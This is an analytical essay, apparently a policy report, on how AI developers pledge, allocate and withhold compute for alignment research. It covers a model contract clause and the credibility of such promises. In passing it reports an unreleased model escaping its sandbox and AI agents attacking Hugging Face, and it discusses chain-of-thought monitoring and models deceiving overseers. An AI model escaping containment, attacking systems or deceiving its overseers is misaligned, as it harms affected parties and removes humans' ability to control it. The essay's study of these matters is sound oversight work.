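| Alignment research | 2 | 10% |
| Alignment research and testing | 4 | 20% |
| The above and misuse classifiers | 8 | 40% |
| The above and monitoring | 16 | 80% |

Under the broadest definition, the company has almost kept its promise without giving alignment researchers any more compute. OpenAI said its 2023 pledge was in addition to its existing safety work, but did not say how much compute that work used, so outsiders could not tell whether the total had risen. A company that wants to count a broad range of work should publish how much compute that work uses now and promise an increase.

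A definition also needs a rule for work that serves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer in some respects and also makes it a better product. Anthropic counts such work as capability research if it advances both equally, which is a sensible default for a pledge too. The base of the percentage also matters. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work was a share of research and development compute only. If research and development took two-thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, as it did on average in the first half of the year, safety work took about 4% of the total.

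A good test for borderline cases is whether the company would have to run the job anyway to release or operate its product. If so, the compute may be put to good use, but it is not what alignment researchers were asking for.

### Why the cost of monitoring is not a research budget

OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026 that is easy to confuse with the pledge. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and said the amount varies substantially by workload. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described this as dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to the task. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, correctly explained that the figure is not a share of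 OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

Monitoring 100 units of inference at this rate takes 20 more, so even a company that ran only monitored inference would use just a sixth of its compute for monitoring. The real share at OpenAI must be lower, because it required the monitoring only for training and evaluations with tools on its most capable models, and for all tool use by one of them, Astra. In the example above, where monitoring covers 40 of the company's 100 units, it uses 8% of the total.

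Monitoring is an operating cost because it rises when the company trains and tests its models more, and stops when those jobs stop. Alignment researchers cannot use that compute for their own experiments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring, so the company bears the cost itself, as with other security spending.

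If a pledge counted monitoring, the company's safety total would grow whenever it expanded capability training and fall if it paused risky training, as OpenAI did for two weeks that summer. The simplest solution is to leave monitoring out of the promised share and budget for it separately, since cutting it to fund research could make a company less safe.

### The quality of the hardware

A promise of a percentage of chips lets the company choose which chips to give. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, the Superalignment team's small share was on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and uses lower-cost infrastructure for high-volume work. A company with such a mix could meet a percentage target entirely from its cheaper machines. If half of its 100 chips were four times as fast as the rest, it could meet a 20%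 pledge with 20 of the slower ones, which would provide only 8% of its computing capacity.

Adjusting the count for chip generation would correct the total, but some experiments also need many fast chips connected to one another. Twenty small groups of older chips may be useless for training one large model. The pledge should therefore promise the same mix of hardware that capability researchers use, with the same priority in the queue. It should also promise access to the company's current models, because even the best chips are of limited use for studying models that researchers can't access.

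### Who may change the terms

A company may have good reasons to change a pledge, such as a fall in revenue or a discovery that makes a line of research pointless. The pledge should specify who can approve a change and how much notice the researchers get. Changes should apply only to future quarters, so that the company cannot redefine a promise it has already broken.

Anthropic's October 2026 pledge of shares to a public benefit fund raises the same drafting questions as a compute pledge. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the fund would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholder approval. It would receive another 2% for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline that the company had not yet announced. The pledge is unusual because the promised share can grow with the company. But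 the additional 2% is at the board's discretion, so withholding it would not break the promise. The newspaper's description also leaves unclear how the 50% increases are measured. If Anthropic's value tripled from the baseline, the fund could receive an extra 8% with each increase measured from the baseline, or 4% with each measured from the previous step.

A security incident can interrupt the supply of pledged compute even if nobody changes the pledge's terms. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its research computing, and many jobs were still on hold in mid-August. It moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. A pledge could require the developer to give safety work this priority and to count any lost compute as a shortfall to make up later.

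### A model clause

The clause below uses a running share of all the company's compute. Each percentage point commits the company to much more compute than it would in a fixed-base pledge, so the parties may settle on a lower number. In the worked example, a running share of 2% provides as much compute over four years as a constant 20 units, though it arrives later. A company that cannot spare a running share of 20% can promise a smaller one that researchers can still check.

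> (1) In each quarter from [start date] to [end date], the Company will make at least X% of its Capacity available for Alignment Research. It will add any shortfall, in percentage points, to the next quarter's minimum. (2) Capacity means the average computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, that the Company operates or rents for any purpose during that quarter, excluding chips not yet in service and chips that a partner controls. (3) Alignment Research means research whose main purpose is to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as their developers and users intend. It excludes monitoring, misuse filters, routine release testing, and work that advances capabilities at least as much as safety. (4) The head of alignment research decides how to use the compute. The Company may borrow idle chips but must return them within seven days of a request. If the Company closes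 the team, the board will name a successor within 30 days, and the minimum will continue to apply. (5) The Company will provide the same mix of hardware, job priority and access to current models that it gives capability researchers. (6) If the Company suspends computing for security reasons, it will restore Alignment Research first, and any lost compute counts as a shortfall under (1). (7) Only the board may change these terms, with the written consent of the head of alignment research. The Company will publish the old and new wording at least two quarters before a change takes effect.

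## How compute is allocated inside a developer and how a safety team bargains for it

A safety team has to get terms like these from the executives who allocate the company's compute. Several OpenAI executives have described in interviews how they allocate it, and their accounts show what safety research has to compete with.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

The broadest decision is how to divide compute between research and products. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said that OpenAI was so short of compute that it had to cut some projects, including Sora, its video generator. In explaining that decision, he did not say who sets the split between research and products. A safety team should find out early, because research managers can't give it chips that the product side controls.

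At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, set research priorities. In a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every one to two months they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They then use compute to show the research staff, about 500 people at the time, which projects matter most. Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects that OpenAI could not fund for the moment, and that people try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs.

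By June 2026, when Chen gave another interview (*OpenAI's Research Playbook*, 2026), OpenAI was directing more of its research compute from the top. Large blocks went to three to five big bets in each research organisation. Managers made many of the smaller decisions, with flexible pools of compute that they could use to support projects they believed in or to adjust Chen's allocations.

Chen listed three main areas of research: pre-training, which gives a model its general knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason; and alignment combined with post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Alignment researchers may therefore have to compete for a few large blocks of compute with colleagues whose work improves the next product. A project that doesn't get one of these blocks depends on a manager's flexible pool.

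In a Transcript Desk interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki described how OpenAI chooses its priorities. He asks whether researchers understand a method, can expect it to scale, and can build on it later. An alignment method that improves with more compute, like those Leike hoped to develop, could do well on these tests. A one-off investigation into why a model misbehaved would do badly even if the answer was important, so a flexible pool of compute suits it better.

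OpenAI also explicitly budgets a large part of its compute for the methods it considers most scalable. Pachocki acknowledged that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, which could slightly speed up many smaller projects. He accepts the inefficiency because a company that takes on too many projects may fail to do what matters most. A safety team can use the same argument to ask for reserved compute, since OpenAI already tolerates some inefficiency to protect its main capabilities research.

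The rankings are more frequent than the quarterly budgets that Kahn reported in 2024. If a project had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of keeping its compute at each review, it would have a 66% chance of keeping it through four quarterly reviews, but only a 28% chance through twelve monthly ones. A new ranking need not change every allocation, but a year-long experiment needs a commitment that lasts beyond one review.

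### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its cofounder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to move compute to projects he thinks are important, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. The report's unnamed sources also said Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. A safety team at Google might therefore win compute through the formal process and still lose it, unless someone with influence over Brin supports the team.

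The same report covers Anthropic, Meta and xAI as buyers and sellers of compute, but does not explain who ranks their research projects or how often. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Meta considered supplying chips to Anthropic too, but decided against it for the time being. A developer can rent spare chips to a rival instead of giving them to its own researchers, so its safety team also competes with outside customers for compute.

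### Sizing a request

If Chen spent ten minutes on each of 300 projects, one round of ranking would take him 50 hours, so a team has to make its case quickly. Its request should list the experiments, name the decision each one will inform, and show how the team calculated the GPU-hours.

Suppose a team has one quarter to find out whether a new training method removes a model's tendency to deceive users or only hides it. The company's current model has 200 billion parameters. The table uses the earlier rules of thumb for H100-class chips, with 25% utilisation for training and for recording the model's internal activity, and 10% for evaluations.

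| Item | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training tests on 2 billion tokens each | 40 × 2,700 | 108,000 |
| Evaluations of the trained models, 1 billion tokens each | 40 × 1,100 | 44,000 |
| Interpretability studies of four of the models | 4 × 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Failed jobs and reruns | 25% of the 192,000 above | 48,000 |
| Growth in model size | 25% of the 240,000 above | 60,000 |
| Total request | | 300,000 |

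Each interpretability study needs about 4,500 GPU-hours to run ten billion tokens through the model, and an assumed 5,500 more to train the networks that analyse the recordings. The growth allowance covers a new model that arrives halfway through the quarter with 50% more parameters. Half the quarter's work then takes 50% more compute, which adds 25% to the total.

The request equals about 137 chips running all quarter and costs $600,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The team should ask for GPU-hours rather than dollars, since the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in the Hindustan Times report. It should also state how many chips it needs at once. One training test takes about 42 hours on 64 chips, so running four at the same time needs 256 chips, nearly twice the average of 137.

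An outside group would struggle to supply this much. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers safety researchers free time on 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Over a quarter, the whole cluster provides the equivalent of roughly 55,000 H100 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the request. But 137 H100s would be less than 0.01% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

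The request should then explain what the team would leave undone with half the compute, because executives can weigh specific consequences more easily than a general warning that safety research will suffer. With 150,000 GPU-hours, the team could run 30 of the 40 training tests and their evaluations on the current model, with the same allowance for reruns, but it would have to drop the interpretability studies and all work on the new model. It could then tell management whether the method changes the current model's behaviour, but not whether the deceptive tendency remains inside that model or whether the method works on the model the company is about to release.

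Very large experiments belong on a separate line of the request, so that management can refuse or postpone them without cutting the rest. Training two 100-billion-parameter models from scratch on ten trillion tokens each, for example, would take about 13.5 million GPU-hours, 45 times as much as everything else in the request.

This method gives a sound minimum for the next quarter, but it won't justify a large percentage pledge. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have supported about 127 projects of this size at once. A team asking for 10% or 20% has to base its case on work it can't yet list in detail, such as automated alignment research. Early results therefore matter because they show whether more compute would produce more useful research.

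Finally, a safety team's request for compute should say whose compute it would take. In Gan's economic model, taking chips from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking them from capability research delays those capabilities but gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Which source harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the finished technology. If that gain is above a certain threshold, the chips should come from customers, because delay would hurt them more. Below the threshold, some should come from capability research as well. In practice, research executives may support taking customers' chips but lack the authority to approve it.

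### Where bargaining power comes from

Even a well-argued request needs either someone who can get it approved or a reason why refusing it would have bad consequences. Most sources of bargaining power are temporary, so the safety team should use them to obtain something that lasts longer.

| Source of power | When it expires | What to obtain first |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor with standing | The sponsor leaves or loses influence | A written minimum and a second executive who will defend it |
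| Researchers who could leave | They resign, or the company finds replacements | Compute that stays with the research if they go |
| A founding or hiring moment | The researchers sign, or the company announces the team | A delivery schedule and the first block of chips |
| Public attention | The company declares the incident resolved, or interest fades | A continuing budget for research into the causes |
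| Results useful to products | Product teams can apply the method themselves | A fixed portion for research with no immediate product use |
| Release rules that require safety evidence | The company approves the model | Compute to study the problems that testing found |

A sponsor can win support for research that most colleagues doubt. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, Chen recalled that OpenAI's work on reasoning models was hard to start because people asked why the company needed it when existing methods worked. He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others for their conviction. After Sutskever left, reasoning research still had Pachocki as an advocate, but the Superalignment team had no one comparable. A sponsor's rank alone may not be enough, as Hassabis's frustration at Google suggests.

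Researchers now have more places to go if they leave a developer. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that 29 new AI laboratories raised $23 billion in two years. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, accounts for $8 billion of reported funding. But a safety researcher who joins one of these companies loses access to the former employer's unreleased models, so a threat to leave is less convincing when the researcher's work depends on those models.

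The threat to leave can also fail when the researcher is famous. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher, to return from his own start-up. According to the Hindustan Times report, he told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Google may have thought the other project was worth the risk of losing him. OpenAI does not try to keep everyone either, and Chen said it aimed to identify the key people and keep them. The strength of a safety team's threat to leave therefore depends on how strongly management believes that some of its members are key people.

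A researcher who resigns in protest can change the public debate but can no longer negotiate a team's budget. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. He felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but found this next to impossible because OpenAI was moving so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A company can also dismiss safety staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that same week, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, though the dismissals may have had nothing to do with compute.

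Researchers have more bargaining power before they join. The price Google paid for Shazeer did not secure the compute he wanted, so a new head of safety research should negotiate compute separately from pay. A new team likewise has more bargaining power before the company announces it. OpenAI benefited from its 2023 pledge as soon as the pledge was public, but the team had to wait for later budgets. A team can reduce the risk of not receiving promised compute by refusing to take part in an announcement until its first chips are available.

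Public attention can move resources quickly. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. However, a company under pressure will usually spend first on preventing a repeat. Brockman said OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That work is valuable, but it does not give alignment researchers more chips. Robinson criticised OpenAI for fixing safety problems only when they emerge. If that is right, a safety team should use an incident to ask for research into the wider cause while executives are still paying attention.

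Useful results are a steadier source of support. Pachocki gave the example of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI does not train this reasoning to look polite or harmless, so it may reveal motives that do not appear in the final answer. Pachocki said this was his main reason for hiding the reasoning from users, because a company that displayed it would eventually have to train it like any other product. Hiding it also had a commercial benefit, since it made the model harder for competitors to copy.

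Management may then fund only the safety research that helps products. An interpretability method that finds bugs in a coding assistant may get plenty of compute, while research into how a much more capable model could deceive its overseers gets little. When a safety team delivers a result that helps products, it should secure a portion of compute for research that doesn't, because it will have less to offer in return once a product team can use the method without help.

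Release rules give a safety team bargaining power each time the company develops a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and says its requirements slow releases. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". When a model can't advance without evidence that only the safety team can produce, managers who want to release it have a reason to give the team compute.

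OpenAI writes these rules, though, and can change them. It also says that its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review its decisions, so a particular model may get no check beyond the safety team's own work. Reviews also require tests of the current model, which can take compute and staff away from longer-term alignment research. A safety team could ask for a rule that no review is complete until the team has had enough compute to run the required tests, with a further allocation to investigate any failures. It has to secure both before it signs off on the model.

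### Separate teams and distributed researchers

A team's bargaining power also depends on its place in the company. After the Superalignment team's leaders resigned in 2024, OpenAI moved its researchers into the wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (The Information, 2024), Holmes reported that several AI safety experts thought having a separate safety team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Critics said that ending the team showed OpenAI was not serious about safety. Holmes thought they had good reason to be sceptical because the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power.

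Distributed researchers can get compute more easily because they can attach their experiments to training runs that the company is already paying for. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, researchers study reasoning that the model produces during ordinary training and use, so obtaining it takes little extra compute. But they need the people in charge of training to leave that reasoning alone, and a separate safety team might have struggled to get them to agree. Pachocki describes alignment as a core part of OpenAI's research and says the company designs its reasoning models with it in mind.

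The disadvantage is that a distributed researcher's manager usually has other goals. If a training run falls behind schedule, the manager can drop the researcher's safety experiment without formally cutting any safety budget. This arrangement also makes it hard to tell how much compute safety research receives. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute" for Astra went into safety and alignment, but he gave no figure and did not separate research from training the product to behave well.

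A separate safety team makes a compute shortfall easier to notice, but it does not guarantee that the team will get its chips or survive, as the Superalignment team found. Outsiders may not even know whether a team still exists. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

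Without figures for the same company under both arrangements, nobody can say for certain which gets more compute. The evidence suggests that distributed researchers have more reliable access to compute for work tied to the next model, because that work shares the model's budget and deadlines. The evidence gives weaker support for leaving long-term alignment research to the general research organisation, because the complaints attributed to Hassabis suggest that long-term work there can lose out on compute even with a senior advocate.

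A sensible compromise is to keep a central alignment team with a guaranteed minimum of compute and place some of its members with the groups that train models. Those members can use the main training runs, but the company should not count that compute towards the team's minimum, since it would be doing those runs anyway.

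## When developers keep such promises and when they do not

A guaranteed minimum of compute helps a safety team only if the company still delivers it after the chips have become more valuable. Economists call a promise credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when doing so means giving up more. A developer can make a promise sincerely and have no such reason to keep it two years later.

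### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) treats the ability to bind oneself as a source of bargaining power. He gives the example of a corporation's right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because its partners could not rely on its word. Schelling writes that two sides need a promise whenever their agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. Safety researchers need such a promise because they decide whether to join or stay before management decides how many chips they get.

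Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why a decision-maker may not do what it announced. In one of their examples, a government does not want houses built on a flood plain, so it could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build anyway and the government then builds levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

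Their two-period model shows exactly what goes wrong. If the company's interests replace the public's, and the derivatives in their condition for the best plan are grouped into three terms, the best amount of compute to deliver satisfies:

A + B × C = 0

The compute that researchers expect to receive can influence whether they join a company or stay there. If a pledge attracts useful people, the company does best by planning to provide more compute than it would choose on the day of delivery. But by then the researchers have already joined. A manager who decides afresh ignores the pledge's earlier effect on those decisions, and stops adding compute when slightly more would bring no further net gain at that point.

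The two answers agree only if B or C is zero, meaning that the pledge attracted nobody or that the people it attracted added nothing. Leike described OpenAI's pledge as an effective retention tool, which suggests that neither was true in OpenAI's case.

Kydland and Prescott add that short-sightedness is not the cause. A manager who thinks carefully about the future may still have no reason to consider how today's decision affected choices that other people made earlier. The company can lose too, because researchers who expect it to break its promise won't join. A developer that wants to recruit them therefore has an interest in limiting its own freedom to break the promise later.

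### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose, to use illustrative dollar figures, that a company has promised 10,000 chips to alignment research and that breaking the promise would cost it $300 million through damage to its reputation and staff departures. If each chip could otherwise earn a margin of $2 an hour, setting them all aside costs about $175 million a year (10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2), so the company keeps its promise. If the margin later rises to $6, the cost rises to about $526 million and the company breaks its promise, even if nobody there has changed their mind about safety.

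| Margin per chip-hour | Yearly cost of keeping the promise | If others are certain to notice a breach | If they have a 50% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $88 million | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| $2 | $175 million | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| $3.42 | $300 million | Indifferent | Breaks it |
| $6 | $526 million | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The margin could plausibly triple. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute for customers rose about sixfold in a year. A breach could also become more damaging, since a larger company may have more to lose from a scandal, but the damage won't necessarily grow as fast as the value of chips.

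The table assumes that the company risks losing $300 million again each year. If it could lose its reputation only once, it would compare that loss with the margin for all the remaining years. Over four years at $2 an hour, that margin is about $700 million, so the company would break the promise immediately. Schelling suggests dividing a large bargain into small consecutive parts, so that each side can test the other with little at stake and stop if it cheats. Quarterly deliveries, each with its own published result, would divide a compute pledge in this way.

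The safety research may also be worth something to the company. Adding this gives a general condition for a company that considers only its own interests. It keeps the promise if:

margin per chip-hour × chip-hours promised ≤ (chance of discovery × loss if discovered) + value of the research to the company

The opportunity cost on the left is low when chips are plentiful or the promised share is small. A company that gives up chips while its rivals do not may lose customers and its technical lead as well as the margin. This cost is lower if its rivals have the same obligation and meet it.

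A breach is more likely to be discovered if it is easy to see. Schelling writes that a negotiator can stake a reputation on a position only if other people can see both the position and the outcome. He cites an American plan from 1950 to reward countries that had sound policies with more Marshall Plan aid and penalise the others with less. The plan was implausible because officials had not set the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's aid had gone up or down. Likewise, if a compute pledge has no clear base, nobody can check whether the developer has kept it.

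A company loses more from being caught breaking its promise if the people who were promised the compute can retaliate, for example by leaving, refusing to approve a release or going to court. The research is also worth more to the company if it cannot release a model without the results, though this mostly favours safety testing.

OpenAI's 20% pledge met few of these conditions, since compute was scarce, outsiders could not see whether it was delivered, and the team lost its sponsor within months. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, called the pledge "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power. But the pledge became expensive only when OpenAI had to deliver the compute.

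### Promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company one or zero on each. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

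The indicator closest to a compute pledge covered a general promise to empower trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company's documents had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection met it. For both, Wang and colleagues cite evidence of authority, such as safety assessments before a launch, but not of budgets. OpenAI missed this indicator despite the highest overall score.

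By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. The companies scored poorly on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and 11 companies scored zero. The results fit the idea that companies most reliably do what also helps them sell products.

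But a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that contradicted them. The commitments' vague wording made scoring harder, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of their judgements.

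The study is also a limited test of whether companies are more likely to keep a promise when their competitors make it too. All 16 companies made much the same commitments, but their scores varied by 70 percentage points, so a shared promise without monitoring did not produce similar conduct. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest AI developers and may score higher simply because they publish more.

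### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's history offers a closer test, because the company kept the easier part of a promise and withdrew the harder part before it had to act on it. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that matched levels of model capability to sets of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic removed that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

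Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly on AI safety as political attention moved to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

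Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy calls this a collective action problem and acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

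Cost seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic says it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and that its policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse. Those safeguards were a condition for releasing its models, which also supports the idea that companies do safety work when a release depends on it. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, where it expected compliance to be much harder. The evidence for this success is the company's own account, but comparing levels within one policy is useful because the company and its stated values stayed largely the same.

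Anthropic's commercial interest is hard to separate from its argument about the public good, since competition would produce both. But the argument is much weaker for a compute commitment than for a pause. A company that gives 5% of its compute to alignment research can keep developing new models, and the research is useful whether or not its rivals do the same. The argument gets stronger as the share grows, because a company that gives 20% might lose its lead.

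People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But the post concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticised the company for giving up firm commitments but preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach later.

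Anthropic was open about the change, but if a company can rewrite its own promise, withdrawing it harms the company much less than breaking it would. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with published safety goals and reports on risk every three to six months. It describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its progress openly. This makes failures easier to see, but a company may lose less by missing a goal it has already called nonbinding. Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals simply because it cannot reach them. It also acknowledges that safety work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, so a safety team has good reason to want a minimum allocation of compute as well as a list of goals.

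The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some citing what competitors do. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of pausing only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time. Similar retreats at four rival companies suggest that competitive pressure is at least part of the explanation.

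Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI and that several panel members share its concerns. The grades therefore call for some caution, but the finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions because it can be checked against the safety frameworks that developers publish. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers compute for safety research, so even a good grade does little to show whether a safety team gets the compute it was promised.

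### Corporate climate targets

Few AI developers have made compute commitments, so a larger sample of corporate promises has to come from another field. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It classed a target as "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the result by 2021.

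| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

The airline Finnair is an example of how a target can disappear. Its 2020 financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some companies replaced old targets with more ambitious ones, so a disappeared target does not always mean the company failed. But Jiang and colleagues calculated from the companies' own data that 63.2% of those whose disappeared targets were for total emissions would have missed them. If that proportion held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28%, missed their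 targets, more than three times the number that reported a failure.

Announcing targets brought companies better media coverage and higher environmental ratings. Those that missed their targets suffered no statistically significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies. The news covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had admitted. After articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what would be expected from market movements, and shareholders of both submitted environmental proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that publicity can hurt companies that miss targets, and that those that admit failure may suffer more than those that say nothing.

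High-emission industries met their targets less often, as expected if cost matters. The evidence on visibility is mixed. Companies that received more media coverage on greenhouse gases met their targets more often and let fewer disappear. But in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, companies met their targets less often, because more targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that companies under pressure may lose less by quietly dropping a target than by missing it. A compute pledge should therefore treat a missing report as a breach. Otherwise, a company could avoid the consequences of a shortfall by not reporting it.

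The 60.8% success rate can't be used to predict how often AI developers will keep compute commitments. A company's emissions depend partly on demand and energy supplies, whereas a developer's managers decide directly where its chips go, so they have fewer excuses for missing a target. But the companies in the study reported their emissions through an established disclosure system, and AI developers have no equivalent for safety compute, which makes a shortfall easier to hide. The finding about incentives is more relevant, because an AI developer can also be praised for making a pledge and face few questions when it expires.

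### The case against a fixed share

A responsible developer could still refuse to promise a fixed share, because a percentage that seems sensible now could be wasteful in two years. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds shows how hard it is to set terms for technology that does not yet exist. But a rule can state in advance how a decision will depend on later conditions, as in Kydland and Prescott's framework. For example, a pledge could allow a smaller share if revenue falls by a third. It should not allow a reduction because chips have become more valuable, since that is when researchers need its protection. Such a rule will sometimes require a company to fund research it would rather have cut, but without that constraint the promise would add nothing to an ordinary budget.

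Reserved chips may also sit idle. If the 10,000 chips in the example had no work for 30% of the year, the company would lose about $158 million at a margin of $6 per chip-hour. Lending them to other teams would recover about $105 million of this, even if the borrowed time earned only $4 per chip-hour because borrowers had to accept interruptions. Lending therefore makes the promise cheaper to keep. The model clause includes the seven-day return rule in case borrowers come to depend on the chips.

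The hardest objection to answer is that safety research may lack people or good ideas more than it lacks chips, in which case a large share of compute would be a poor use of a safety budget. The project in the earlier example of a compute request averaged 137 chips over a quarter, so the 10,000 chips would support 73 such projects at once. To use them all, a team of 25, about the size of the Superalignment team when it closed, would have to run nearly three projects per member. The chips cost $526 million at the higher margin, which could instead pay for more than 500 researchers at an assumed $1 million each.

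But a shortage of researchers can partly result from a shortage of chips, because good researchers may avoid a company where they cannot run their experiments. The team's own records can help show which shortage matters more. A queue of well-designed experiments points to a shortage of chips. If the team's allocation instead stays idle for several quarters despite good access to models and hardware, the company should hire more researchers before it adds compute.

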